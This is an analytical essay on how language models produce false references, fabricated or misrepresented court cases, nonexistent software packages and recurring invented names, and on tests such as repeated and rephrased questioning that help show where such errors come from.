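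The choice of rule also affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a real title with a working identifier in almost the same share of responses, 77.6% and 76.6%. But Opus got every field right in 54.6% of its responses and Sonnet in only 19.9%.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, use the opposite rule from the title search. Their system for checking references tests the title, authors, identifier, venue and year against a real record, and multiplies the results:

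S = I(title) × I(authors) × I(identifier) × I(venue) × I(year)

Each I is 1 if the field is consistent with the record and 0 if not, with some allowance for differences between preprints and published versions. If any field is inconsistent, S is zero and the reference counts as "fake". S therefore can't measure distance, because it gives the MuSR reference the same result as the paper by John Smith and Jane Doe. It is still a sensible standard for an editor, who needs every reference to be right.

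### False references copied from earlier papers

A false reference can be far from every real record and still come from an earlier document. One of GPTZero's 100 references credits Z. Zhu and five others with "Neuralrgb-d", a paper that did not appear at the 2022 computer vision conference listed in the reference. Ansari found the same false reference in the first version of an earlier preprint by Beltran and colleagues about mapping the inside of the body with an endoscope. Beltran and colleagues corrected it in later versions.

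Ansari suggests that a language model learned the reference from the preprint and reproduced it, and calls this "contamination inheritance". The match makes some connection likely, but it doesn't show that a model's memory was involved. The NeurIPS authors could have copied the entry from the preprint, or a chatbot with web search could have found it. The two groups might have used similar models that produced the same reference independently. The preprint's number dates it to December 2024, a year before the conference, which left little time for a developer to train a model on it and for the authors to use that model.

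Topaz and colleagues tested for inheritance more broadly. In 50 of their 69 passages, the missing reference was a fabricated one that they had already found in a published paper. If models often learned false references from the literature, they should sometimes have supplied the same ones, but only 0.1% of the identifiers matched, and the titles had an average similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test isn't conclusive, because some of the passages may have appeared too late to be in the older models' training data, but it suggests that inheritance is uncommon.

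Researchers could look for more cases among references that several models give. Naser found that 95.6% of the titles given by at least three models were real. The remaining 4.4% may include inherited references, since models are unlikely to invent the same title independently. Others will be real papers that the program failed to match.

An inherited reference doesn't fit easily into either kind of error. It is a fabrication by definition, because no real record exists for it, but the model may have reproduced a passage from its training data exactly.

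### Allowing for several sources

Naser's score and the rule in *CiteAudit* compare a false reference with one real record at a time. To measure a chimera, a program would have to keep the fields separate and look for the smallest set of records that together supply all of them. A correct reference needs one record. The DeepFM reference needs two, and the reference on compressing neural networks needs at least three because its authors, title and arXiv number came from different papers. Any part that appears in no record, such as a nonexistent journal, would remain unexplained.

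The number of records isn't enough on its own, because a large catalogue can supply almost any common surname or year. The measure would also need to estimate how many matches to expect by chance. Suppose the catalogue contains *N* records, and a fraction *f₁* of them share one part with the reference, *f₂* share another, and so on. If the parts are independent, the expected number of records that match on all of them is

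E = N × f₁ × f₂ × …

Suppose a catalogue holds 100 million papers, of which one in 20 dates from 2021, one in 100 has a first author named Wang and one in 10,000 concerns few-shot learning. Then E = 5, so about five papers would match the EFL reference in all three ways by chance, and finding one such paper is no evidence that the model was recalling it. A match on two uncommon surnames is much more informative. If each surname appears in one record in 100,000, the expected number of records containing both by chance is only 0.01, so a paper that contains both is a likely source of the pair.

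The fields of a real reference aren't independent, however. Researchers who work on few-shot learning are more likely to publish at certain conferences and in certain years, and a model that has learned these associations will produce combinations that resemble real papers even if it recalls none of them. For a better baseline, researchers could randomly shuffle authors, titles and years among real references on one topic and measure how closely the results match some real record. They could also build titles out of words from several papers. If such mixtures often counted as near misses, the high share of near misses in Naser's sample would be poor evidence that the models were distorting particular papers.

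Shuffling parts among real references would also produce test cases with several known sources. Shi and colleagues created 2,500 false references by changing parts of real ones, so each has a single source. GPTZero's detector caught 72.4% of these and 72.4% of 467 false references from real papers. Shi and colleagues argue from this that their false references resemble natural errors, but a detector can catch two sets equally often even if they contain different kinds of error. A measure of distance should distinguish an altered record from a mixture of several, and testing it on both kinds would show whether it does.

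Finally, the search would have to cover false references already in circulation as well as real records. Otherwise an inherited reference like "Neuralrgb-d" would seem to have no source, even if a model had copied it word for word.

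## Real court cases given false holdings

If a text cites a source correctly but misstates what it found, checking the reference against a catalogue won't reveal the error. Such errors matter especially in law, because lawyers cite a case mainly for its *holding*, the legal principle it stands for. American courts often have to follow the holdings of earlier cases.

A legal citation identifies a case but doesn't include the holding. "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co., 516 U.S. 217 (1996)" gives the names of the opposing parties, then the volume, reporter, first page and year. A *reporter* is a series of books containing courts' opinions. "U.S." stands for the U.S. Reports, which cover only the Supreme Court. The Federal Reporter (F.2d or F.3d, depending on the series) covers the federal courts of appeals, and the Federal Supplement covers the district courts below them. Citations to these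 two also name the court, such as "11th Cir." for the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

In *Zicherman*, the Supreme Court held that the Warsaw Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability, did not let a plaintiff recover damages for the lost companionship of a dead relative. In 2023, ChatGPT cited a case with the same name but a different court, year and subject.

### The false cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

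Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had missed the Montreal Convention's two-year deadline for suing. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had suspended the deadline, and ChatGPT supplied several that did not exist. A colleague cited them in court in March 2023. When the judge demanded copies, the lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes this as the first high-profile instance of a lawyer citing hallucinated cases.

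In the June 2023 *Mata v. Avianca* order that fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, Judge Castel compared the false opinions with real court records. He discussed "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" at greatest length.

| Part | In "Varghese" | Real record |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | Varghese | No party of that name in the Eleventh Circuit since its electronic records began in 2010 |
| Reporter and page | 925 F.3d 1339 | Part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a case from the D.C. Circuit |
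| Docket number | 18-13694 | *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
| Judges | Adalberto Jordan, Robin Rosenbaum, Patrick Higginbotham | Jordan and Rosenbaum sit on the Eleventh Circuit, Higginbotham on the Fifth |
| Court and year | Eleventh Circuit, 2019 | The year is right for volume 925, but the court is wrong for that page |

The story is also inconsistent. It begins with Susan Varghese's claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then turns to Anish Varghese, whom the airline had denied boarding on an overbooked flight. The "Varghese" opinion combines real judges and identifiers from at least two unrelated cases, and no single real case appears to be its source. But the clerk searched only one court's cases since 2010, so the name might have come from a real case in another court or an earlier year.

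"Zicherman" appears as a precedent within "Varghese", and the lawyers told the court that they couldn't find it.

| Field | False citation | Supreme Court case | Case at the false citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines | The same | Miccosukee Tribe v. United States |
| Volume | 516 | 516 | 516 |
| Reporter | F.3d | U.S. | F.3d |
| First page | 1237 | 217 | 1235 |
| Court | Eleventh Circuit | Supreme Court | Eleventh Circuit |
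| Year | 2008 | 1996 | 2008 |

The false citation has the same volume number as the real Supreme Court case, though the order doesn't mention this. ChatGPT may have taken "516" from the real citation and then named the wrong reporter. Every later field fits volume 516 of the Federal Reporter instead of the U.S. Reports.

Another false citation in "Varghese" also has the right volume number but the wrong reporter. The real *In re BDC 56 LLC* is at 330 F.3d 111, but ChatGPT put it at 330 B.R. 466, in the Bankruptcy Reporter. These are the only two false citations for which the order names a real case with the same title. Since reporters can run to hundreds of volumes, two matching volume numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence. The wrong reporters also suit the context, a federal appeals court's discussion of bankruptcy. Both citations are therefore probably garbled versions of real ones.

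The order also identifies the real cases that appear at nine of the false reporter citations. The year matches the false citation in all eight cases for which the order gives one, and the court matches in five of the nine. In these examples, the real Eleventh Circuit cases all appear after page 1,000, while those from the Third and Fourth Circuits begin before page 710. ChatGPT may have learned which years go with which volumes, and perhaps which pages go with which courts, without correctly linking them to the parties. The toy model of references makes the same kind of mistake.

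"Varghese" also cites six real cases with correct names and citations, though it attributes one to the wrong court. Castel found that none of the six contained the words quoted from it or supported the point it was cited for. For example, *Begier v. I.R.S.* is about whether a bankruptcy trustee can recover payments from the tax authority, and *Kaiser Steel Corp. v. W. S. Ranch Co.* is about pausing a federal case while a state court decides a related one. Schwartz's argument depended on the federal bankruptcy stay, which automatically halts lawsuits against a bankrupt party, and neither case discusses it.

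### Questions about real cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested how often models make such errors. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts and devised 14 tasks, from naming the court to stating the holding. The main tests used only real cases, so every wrong answer attached something false to a real case. On questions they could check against existing records, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. These models are several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

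The table gives GPT-4's error rates, in percent, for six of the tasks. All the prompts except those about holdings included a few example answers.

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0 | 49.1 | 83.1 |
| What is its citation? | 68.9 | 46.8 | 27.0 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 79.9 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45.2 | 49.8 | – |
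| What is a quotation from it? | 85.4 | 63.7 | 74.3 |
| What is its central holding? | At least 60 | At least 83 | At least 77 |

Naming the court was trivial for Supreme Court cases, because the prompt gave the citation and "U.S." identifies the court. GPT-4 did little better than random guessing at saying whether a court had affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision.

The quotation results depended heavily on the prompt. Without example answers, GPT-4's error rate was 31.2% for the Supreme Court and 0.1% for the other courts. The model is very unlikely to have quoted obscure opinions almost perfectly. Probably it usually declined, which Dahl and colleagues did not count as an error, and the examples led it to invent quotations instead. They report that refusals were rare overall, but this task may have been an exception.

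Dahl and colleagues had no database of holdings for checking the last row, so they asked the model twice about each of 100 cases per level, with some randomness in its output, and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but the method misses errors that the model repeats, so they treat the share of contradictory pairs, *c*, as a minimum error rate.

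This overstates the minimum for a single answer, because one answer in a contradictory pair may be correct. If a model gives the right holding with probability *p*, both answers are right with probability *p*², and such a pair contains no contradiction. So *c* can't exceed 1 − *p*², which means that

error rate = 1 − p ≥ 1 − √(1 − c)

The guaranteed error rate is about 37% for the Supreme Court, where *c* is 0.60, about 59% for the courts of appeals, and about 52% for the district courts. GPT-4 still gave false holdings for a large share of real cases.

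Wrong answers about authorship often named prominent judges. Llama 2 credited too many opinions to Joseph Story, an influential 19th-century justice, much as false references disproportionately name researchers with many publications. Errors were less common for prominent Supreme Court cases, and for three of the four models they dropped sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence.

A user can also supply the false combination. Dahl and colleagues asked about dissenting opinions by judges who had not dissented. GPT-4 answered as if the premise were true for 69.1% of Supreme Court cases and 84.2% of appeals cases. Schwartz's prompts similarly asked for cases supporting a conclusion and left little room for the answer that there were none.

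### When the model has the opinion

Legal research tools try to prevent such errors through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the software searches a database for relevant documents and adds excerpts to the model's prompt. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three such tools between March and May of that year. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one in six questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so on one in three. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which gave them more opportunities for error.

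Magesh and colleagues count two kinds of answer as hallucinations. An answer is *incorrect* if it contains a false statement, and *misgrounded* if it is correct but cites a source that doesn't support it. In their example, it is incorrect to say that Americans have no right to same-sex marriage, and misgrounded to say that the Constitution protects this right and cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

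This definition of misgrounding leaves out many false holdings because Magesh and colleagues assessed sources only for correct answers. For example, Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has received part of the loan money back. The Supreme Court held the opposite, so the researchers classed the answer as incorrect rather than misgrounded.

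A tool that retrieves the right case can still misstate its holding, because a court's opinion also describes the lower court's ruling, both sides' arguments and earlier cases. The tool may present one of these as the court's own conclusion, combining a real case with a false holding drawn from the same document. In *Doo v. Packwood*, an appeals court reversed a trial court's refusal to enforce a ban on running a grocery store in a certain building, but Westlaw's tool reported the trial court's view as the holding. In a case about the online game Second Life, the tool attributed the defendant company's promise about players' intellectual property to the court.

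The search step can introduce other errors. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by another judge, probably because the plaintiff's name resembled the judge's. The companies' databases also contain overruled cases, and a search based on similar wording may not distinguish them from current law.

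Magesh and colleagues looked for likely causes by comparing the answers with the retrieved documents. Poor searches contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, which include misreading a relevant document, contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. These figures are uncertain because the researchers could see which documents the software had retrieved but not which passages the model had received. The researchers also suspect that Westlaw's tool sometimes adds citations after writing a statement, which could attach a real case to a claim that came from elsewhere.

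LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, since the case is real. The products have changed since 2024, so their error rates may have changed too.

### What courts have noticed

Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. For *Mata*, it records ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The database contained 2,184 rulings by 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that publishes legal guidance.

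The latest available breakdown comes from Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), published in July, when there were about 1,800 rulings.

| Type | Approximate number | Share of rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated case | 1,500 | 83% |
| Misrepresented case | 750 | 42% |
| False quotation | 500 | 28% |

If these numbers count rulings, they add up to 950 more than the total. A ruling that involves all three types is counted three times and so adds two to this excess, the most any ruling can add, which means at least 475 rulings must involve more than one type. But misrepresented real cases can also be the only problem, as in *Matter of Matos*, a New York case from November 2025 that Charlotin lists for three misrepresented cases and no fabricated ones.

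A ruling from May 2026 involved false quotations from real cases. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Jerry Edwards, a federal judge in Louisiana, found that seven quotations in a lawyer's filing either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. The lawyer had used Anthropic's Claude to write it. After a law clerk caught other fabricated quotations in the first draft, the lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reviewing it. Edwards fined him $1,000.

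False material can also get into a court's own decision. In *Payne v. State*, also from May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order. Charlotin records two fabricated and two misrepresented cases, and lists both the prosecutor and the judge as relying on them. If such an order enters a legal database before anyone corrects it, a research tool could retrieve the false holding from a real judicial document.

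The database can't show how common each type of error is, because it includes only errors that courts noticed and mentioned. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) points out that many hallucinations probably escape notice, and that judges don't always mention the ones they find. Most American rulings come from state trial courts, whose decisions rarely appear in the databases that Charlotin and others can search.

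This selection probably favours fabricated cases. A failed search raises suspicion about an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to discover that its holding is false. If courts noticed 80% of fabricated cases and 20% of misrepresented ones, the 1,500 and 750 rulings would represent about 1,900 and 3,750 incidents, and misrepresentation would be about twice as common as fabrication. But lawyers misrepresented cases long before language models, and some of the errors that courts attribute to AI may be the lawyers' own.

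### A distorted case or an invented one

A model can recall a case's citation accurately and still invent its holding, so the citation and the holding need to be judged separately.

Whether a false holding appears somewhere in the real opinion helps show whether it was distorted or invented. The false holding attributed to *Doo v. Packwood* appears in the opinion as the trial court's view, so it distorts that case. The point for which "Varghese" cites *Begier* does not appear in the real opinion, which never discusses the bankruptcy stay. ChatGPT attached an invented holding to a real name. The most likely source of that holding is Schwartz's request for cases in which bankruptcy had suspended the deadline.

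When a model answers from memory, a match between its false holding and the text of the opinion is weaker evidence that it drew on the real dispute. Opinions usually describe the losing side's argument, so the opposite of almost any holding will appear somewhere in the text. GPT-4's near-random answers about whether a court had affirmed or reversed could mean that it remembered the dispute but not the result, or that it remembered nothing and guessed. A holding stated backwards would be misremembered only if the model had drawn on the real dispute.

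To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could compare a false holding with the opinion in the named case and with opinions in other cases on the same subject. If the holding were no closer to the named case than to the others, there would be little reason to think the model had recalled more about the case than its citation. "Zicherman" would still be hard to classify as a whole, because its citation keeps the parties and volume number of the Supreme Court case, but the bankruptcy argument that ChatGPT apparently attached to it did not come from that case.

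## What repeated and rephrased questions reveal about the source of an error

Asking a question again provides evidence about the model itself, whereas comparing a false output with real records shows only how closely they resemble each other. The model should repeat an output it recalled, but give a different answer if it made the output up. Dahl and colleagues relied on this idea when they looked for contradictions between two descriptions of the same court case. A related test is *re-elicitation*, asking for the same fact in other words or with other sampling settings, without adding information.

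### References that come back

Because Naser ran each prompt three times on each model, he could check whether references that came back were more likely to be real.

| Where the reference appeared | Share that matched a real paper |
|---|---|
| In one of a model's three runs | 28.6% |
| In at least two of the three runs | 88.9% |
| In the output of only one model | 16.5% |
| In the output of two models | 87.4% |
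| In the output of three models | 91.8% |
| In the output of four models | 92.1% |
| In the output of five or more models | 97% |

A user could apply this without a catalogue by asking three times and keeping only the references that recur. Naser argues that real references recur reliably because they are anchored in the training data, while false ones vary because the model generates them anew each time.

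This explanation makes the two cases sound more different than they are, because a model draws the tokens of real and false references in the same way. Suppose a model includes a certain reference in its answer with probability *q*, independently in each run. If the reference appears at all in three runs, the probability that it appears at least twice is

(3q² − 2q³) / (1 − (1 − q)³)

This is about 10% when *q* is 10%, 57% when *q* is 50%, and 97% when *q* is 90%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the reference is real, so a false reference with a probability of 90% would come back as reliably as a real one with the same probability. Naser's figures suggest that few false references are that probable, but his program still couldn't match about one in nine of the recurring references to a real paper. Some of these are probably real papers that the program missed, and the rest are false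 references that the model gave more than once.

Variation between answers is also a poor sign that a reference was invented. Naser prompted models for at least eight papers on a broad topic, so a model could leave a real paper out of the second run because it listed others. If a model gets one paper's title wrong in three slightly different ways, a program that compares titles may count three separate references that each appeared once, even though all three have the same target record.

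Some of the agreement may come from the prompts that supplied a list of real papers, if Naser's figures include those prompts. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they have similar training, because they could share a false association as easily as a true one. Naser measured the overlap between two models as the number of titles both gave divided by the number either gave. The overlap was between 0.15 and 0.25 for most pairs, but 0.54 for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same developer.

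### Who wrote a paper that doesn't exist?

A request for papers on a topic has many correct answers. A more precise test gives the model one field of a reference and asks for another. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) compared this test with asking a model whether a paper exists. They took the idea from police interviews, in which detectives separately ask witnesses for details they could not easily invent in the same way.

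The researchers asked each of six models to list five titles for each of 200 computer science topics. They labelled a title false if an exact search on Bing returned nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with at least 99 of the labels. The share of false titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, though all six models are now long out of date.

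For each title, the researchers then asked the same model three times, in separate conversations, who the authors were. They also had the model compare the answers in pairs and estimate how much the lists of names overlapped, from 0 to 100%. The average was the title's score. If the model declined to name any authors, the overlap counted as zero. For the direct test, the researchers asked ten times whether the paper existed and counted the yes answers.

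With GPT-4, the author test separated real titles from false ones with an AUC of 0.878, about as well as the best version of the direct question (0.887). The author test was the best single method for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, and combining both kinds of question worked even better. Neither kind worked well for the smallest Llama models.

One of the paper's examples is the false title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When asked who wrote it, a model listed Mark Braverman and three others in one answer, Ran Gelles and two others in another, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in a third. All are real researchers in theoretical computer science. Rao and Yehudayoff wrote a book called *Communication Complexity and Applications*, so the false title may be a distorted version of that one, and the third answer was correct for the book. The disagreement between answers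 correctly indicated that the title was false, but it doesn't rule out that the title came from a real work.

The test's failures are at least as informative as its successes. GPT-4 produced the false title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and, when asked three times who wrote it, named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman each time. They wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. For "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", two of three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic *Exploratory Data Analysis*. The test failed to detect these false references because the answers agreed, but that agreement helps identify the real book probably behind each one.

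It still does not prove recall. Agrawal and colleagues describe such names as likely authors that the model infers from the title. Tukey's name is so closely tied to the phrase "exploratory data analysis" that a model might give it for any invented title containing those words. To test this, researchers could ask about many invented titles on the same subject. If Tukey's name came up only for titles resembling his book, the book would be a more plausible source than the subject.

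Many of the false titles also combined several real ones. "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing", for example, could come from "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control for Grid Computing" and "Access Control in Cloud Computing". If the model alternated between the two papers' author lists, its answers would disagree, but not because it was guessing. An overlap score does not distinguish alternation from guessing, so the names need checking against the possible sources.

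A model often gives inconsistent answers about a title it has just invented, so Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false references may come partly from how models generate text. The results support this for many false titles, but the textbook example shows that they don't support the stronger claim that a consistent answer comes from a stored record.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build software from *packages*, collections of reusable code downloaded from public registries such as PyPI for the language Python. Language models sometimes write code that relies on packages that don't exist. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) credits Spracklen and colleagues and Krishna and colleagues with the foundational studies of the problem. Both groups found that the error rate depends on the model, its size and the programming language.

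A registry makes these errors easy to detect, as a catalogue does for references. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes an evaluation in which 16 models made more than a million package recommendations in response to about 40,000 programming questions. It also explains that an attacker can exploit repetition by collecting the false names that models produce most often, registering them and filling the packages with malicious code. Anyone who later follows a model's advice to use one of these packages installs that code. The attack depends on the model giving the same false name to different people, which should not happen if the model is purely guessing.

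Some false package names are chimeras. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) examined packages for the language Go, which programmers identify by web address. More than half of the GitHub addresses that the models generated did not exist. Other false addresses typically joined a real host for Go packages, such as gopkg.in, to a nonexistent path. The host appears in thousands of addresses, so a model asked the same question repeatedly could easily reproduce the host every time while the path varied.

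Whole names seem to recur more often in some models and settings than in others. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) looked for false packages in code from real conversations with chatbots, mostly GPT-3.5, and put some of the same prompts to newer models. Names that appeared in hundreds of pieces of code were never false. The newer models made fewer errors, and their false names tended to appear only once. This agrees with Naser's finding that recurring references are usually real.

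Counting names across conversations can miss a false name that a model gives every time it is asked one particular question but never in answer to other questions. An attacker who knew that question could still exploit the false name.

### The career of Elena Vasquez

Invented people show more clearly that a model's output can be stable without a real record behind it. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used 30 different prompts to ask models from three developers for fictional experts, including a marine biologist, a historian of ancient Rome and the lead author of a fictional paper. They used other sets of 30 prompts to ask for two or three people who worked together.

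The table gives the highest rates they found in each family of models.

| Models | Most common name | Share of single-person answers | Usual partner | Share of two-person answers with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez | About two-thirds | Marcus Chen | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss | 23% | None | – |

The models describe experts named Elena Vasquez who do not exist, although real people have that name. Every prompt was different, so the name recurred across changes in both subject and wording. It appeared in about two-thirds of Claude Sonnet 4's answers but only 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to deliberate suppression by the developer, though changes in the training data could also have caused it.

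They also claim that the pairs occur far more often than chance would predict. For Claude Sonnet 4, the evidence is thin. Elena Vasquez appeared in 60% of its two-person answers and Marcus Chen in 30%, so if the names were independent, they would appear together in 18%. The observed figure was 23%. In 30 answers, that is the difference between about five and about seven. The evidence is stronger for all nine Claude models combined, where independence predicts about 13 answers with both names and there were 26. So Claude models probably do have some tendency to produce the two names together, a stable association that isn't part of any record.

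Even a name that a model gives consistently can depend on the question. Brzozowski and Chung cite an experiment by Jochen Voss, who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a software developer's name 100 times and got Marcus Chen every time. In their own test of that model, none of the 30 answers about a single researcher included Marcus Chen. Someone who only repeated Voss's question might conclude that the model had stored a fact about a developer called Marcus Chen, but asking for a different kind of expert would have cast doubt on this.

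The comparison with false references is limited because these prompts asked for fiction and had no correct answer, so inventing a name was not an error. The result still refutes the general rule that made-up outputs vary and only recalled ones repeat.

One reason a made-up name is stable may be that it appears often in fiction in the training data. Brzozowski and Chung cite Guillaume Laforge, who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 book descriptions. A model could learn a name from such text and then give it to every scientist it invents. Stable inventions also resemble the spurious states of a Hopfield network, but that comparison isn't needed to explain a name that the training data repeats many times.

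Public archives can also contain records under invented names. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo, a public research archive, for papers supposedly published in two journals that don't exist, and found 1,655 with working DOIs. The papers were dated 2020 to 2023, but almost all of their DOIs dated from March and April 2026. The most frequent author name was Elena Vasquez, which appeared on 77 papers even though the researchers had not searched for it. A program that checks only whether a DOI works would accept these papers as real.

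Such papers could make repeating a question less useful in future. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026), an article for 404 Media, reports Brzozowski's concern that text containing these names is now entering the training data of all models. Models from different developers might then agree on the same nonexistent expert. Something similar may already happen in fiction. Maiberg notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are all likely to use the name Elias Thorne, often for a lighthouse keeper.

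### Errors that another wording corrects

While the tests so far checked whether a model repeats an output, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether the correct answer ever appears. If a model answers a question wrongly but answers a rephrased version correctly, it must have had some access to the answer all along, unless the correct answer was a lucky guess.

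Kim and colleagues start with an original prompt, c₀, and a set of test conditions, V. Each condition combines a paraphrase of the question, an instruction about how to answer, and a setting for the random draw, and none may add a hint. The model's reply under condition *c*, written r(c), is correct, expresses uncertainty or commits to a wrong answer. If the model doesn't answer c₀ correctly, the question gets one of three labels, depending on the replies to c₀ and under all the conditions in V.

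| Label | Formal condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | For some *c*, r(c) is correct | At least one wording gets the right answer |
| Expressed uncertainty | For every *c*, r(c) is not correct; for some *c*, r(c) expresses uncertainty | The model never gets it right but admits doubt at least once |
| Confabulation | For every *c*, r(c) is neither correct nor uncertain | The model gives a confident wrong answer every time |

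The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory, without intent to deceive. Kim and colleagues count both as hallucinations. They exclude expressed uncertainty because it warns the user that the answer may be wrong.

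By this definition, a model confabulates whether it gives ten different false titles or the same false title ten times. The label therefore covers both varied guesses and stable inventions, which the earlier tests would separate.

### Why the labels can move only one way

Adding paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. An error counts as a confabulation only if every reply is wrong, so a single correct reply makes it a semantic illusion, and later wrong replies don't change that. If the model admits doubt under new conditions, a confabulation can also become expressed uncertainty, which can still become a semantic illusion.

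Kim and colleagues tested up to 30 paraphrases per question. As they added paraphrases, they reclassified 18% to 24% of the confabulations as semantic illusions, and the rate levelled off. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on how many of the answers the model cannot produce. With about ten paraphrases, the labels already agreed well with those from the full set.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two fairly small open models, on questions from the trivia collections TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models had no access to search. The researchers used five sampling settings and three instructions that asked for a short answer. In a second version of the test, they added a fourth instruction telling the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table gives the share of wrongly answered questions under each label with ten paraphrases.

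| Label | Without the invitation to express uncertainty | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

For most of the wrong answers, the set also contained a correct one. Nearly nine in ten confabulations disappeared when the researchers invited the models to admit doubt. This fits the argument that models often guess because nothing in the prompt encourages them to decline. But a single "I don't know" under any condition is enough to change the label, so the models may still have given confident wrong answers most of the time. The labels also don't show how often the same instruction made a model decline a question it could have answered.

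The large share of semantic illusions should be interpreted with similar care. In the typical case, Gemma answered only 17% of the 30 paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. Kim and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases accidentally hinted at the answer by measuring how much each one changed the probability of the correct answer. The average change was close to zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations.

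This check makes hints an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out luck. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing correctly, 10 independent guesses will include at least one correct answer 40% of the time, and 30 guesses will 79% of the time. Real replies to similar prompts aren't independent, so the true figures would be lower. To estimate how often luck produces a correct answer, researchers could ask models about invented facts, which no model could have learned, and count the correct answers.

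### How far the labels predict correction

If semantic illusions come from knowledge that the model can reach, they should be easier to correct than confabulations. Kim and colleagues tested this with existing methods for detecting and reducing hallucinations, which received only the original question, without the paraphrases or labels. Across seven methods that estimate a model's uncertainty, an average of 29.5% of the detected semantic illusions ended up with a correct answer, compared with 3.9% of the detected confabulations. When they used the labels from the version with the invitation, the figures were 30.4% and 2.2%.

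One might object that the result is circular, since a confabulation is by definition an error that rephrasing doesn't correct. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appeared for methods that don't rephrase anything, which answers part of the objection. But a question that a model gets right under several wordings may be easier for it, and almost any method will then be more likely to succeed. The gap shows that the label is useful in practice, but not that the two kinds of error have different causes.

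Methods that brought in outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, far more than other methods did. But they corrected more semantic illusions than confabulations. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added information often did not include the missing fact.

Without the invitation to express uncertainty, the seven detection methods missed about a third of both kinds of error. With it, they missed half of the few remaining confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions. Methods that used the model's internal state detected confabulations best, while those that relied on expressions of doubt in the text did worst. A confident false reference contains no such expressions, and if the model also repeats it each time, comparing several answers won't reveal it either.

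### Testing a chimera field by field

A trivia question has one short answer, whereas a reference has several fields, and a model can get some right and others wrong. Kim and colleagues didn't test references, but researchers could adapt their method by keeping one field fixed and asking the model for the others.

The false MuSR reference has the right title but the wrong authors and venue. Researchers could give a model the title and ask for the authors in ten different ways, then do the same for the venue and the year. If any wording produced all five real authors, the author error would count as a semantic illusion, and the model would probably have some usable link between the title and those names. The venue could still be a confabulation, in which case a single label for the whole reference would hide the difference between the two errors.

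The fields also differ in how easy they are to guess. The probabilities of a correct guess in this table are only illustrative.

| Field | Chance of one correct guess | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 20% | 89% |
| Venue | 10% | 65% |
| Complete author list | 0.1% | 1% |

A correct year would therefore be weak evidence that the model had learned that detail, but a complete author list would be strong evidence. Researchers could estimate how often guesses would be right for each bibliographic detail by asking the same questions about invented titles on the same subject and counting how often the answers matched the real paper.

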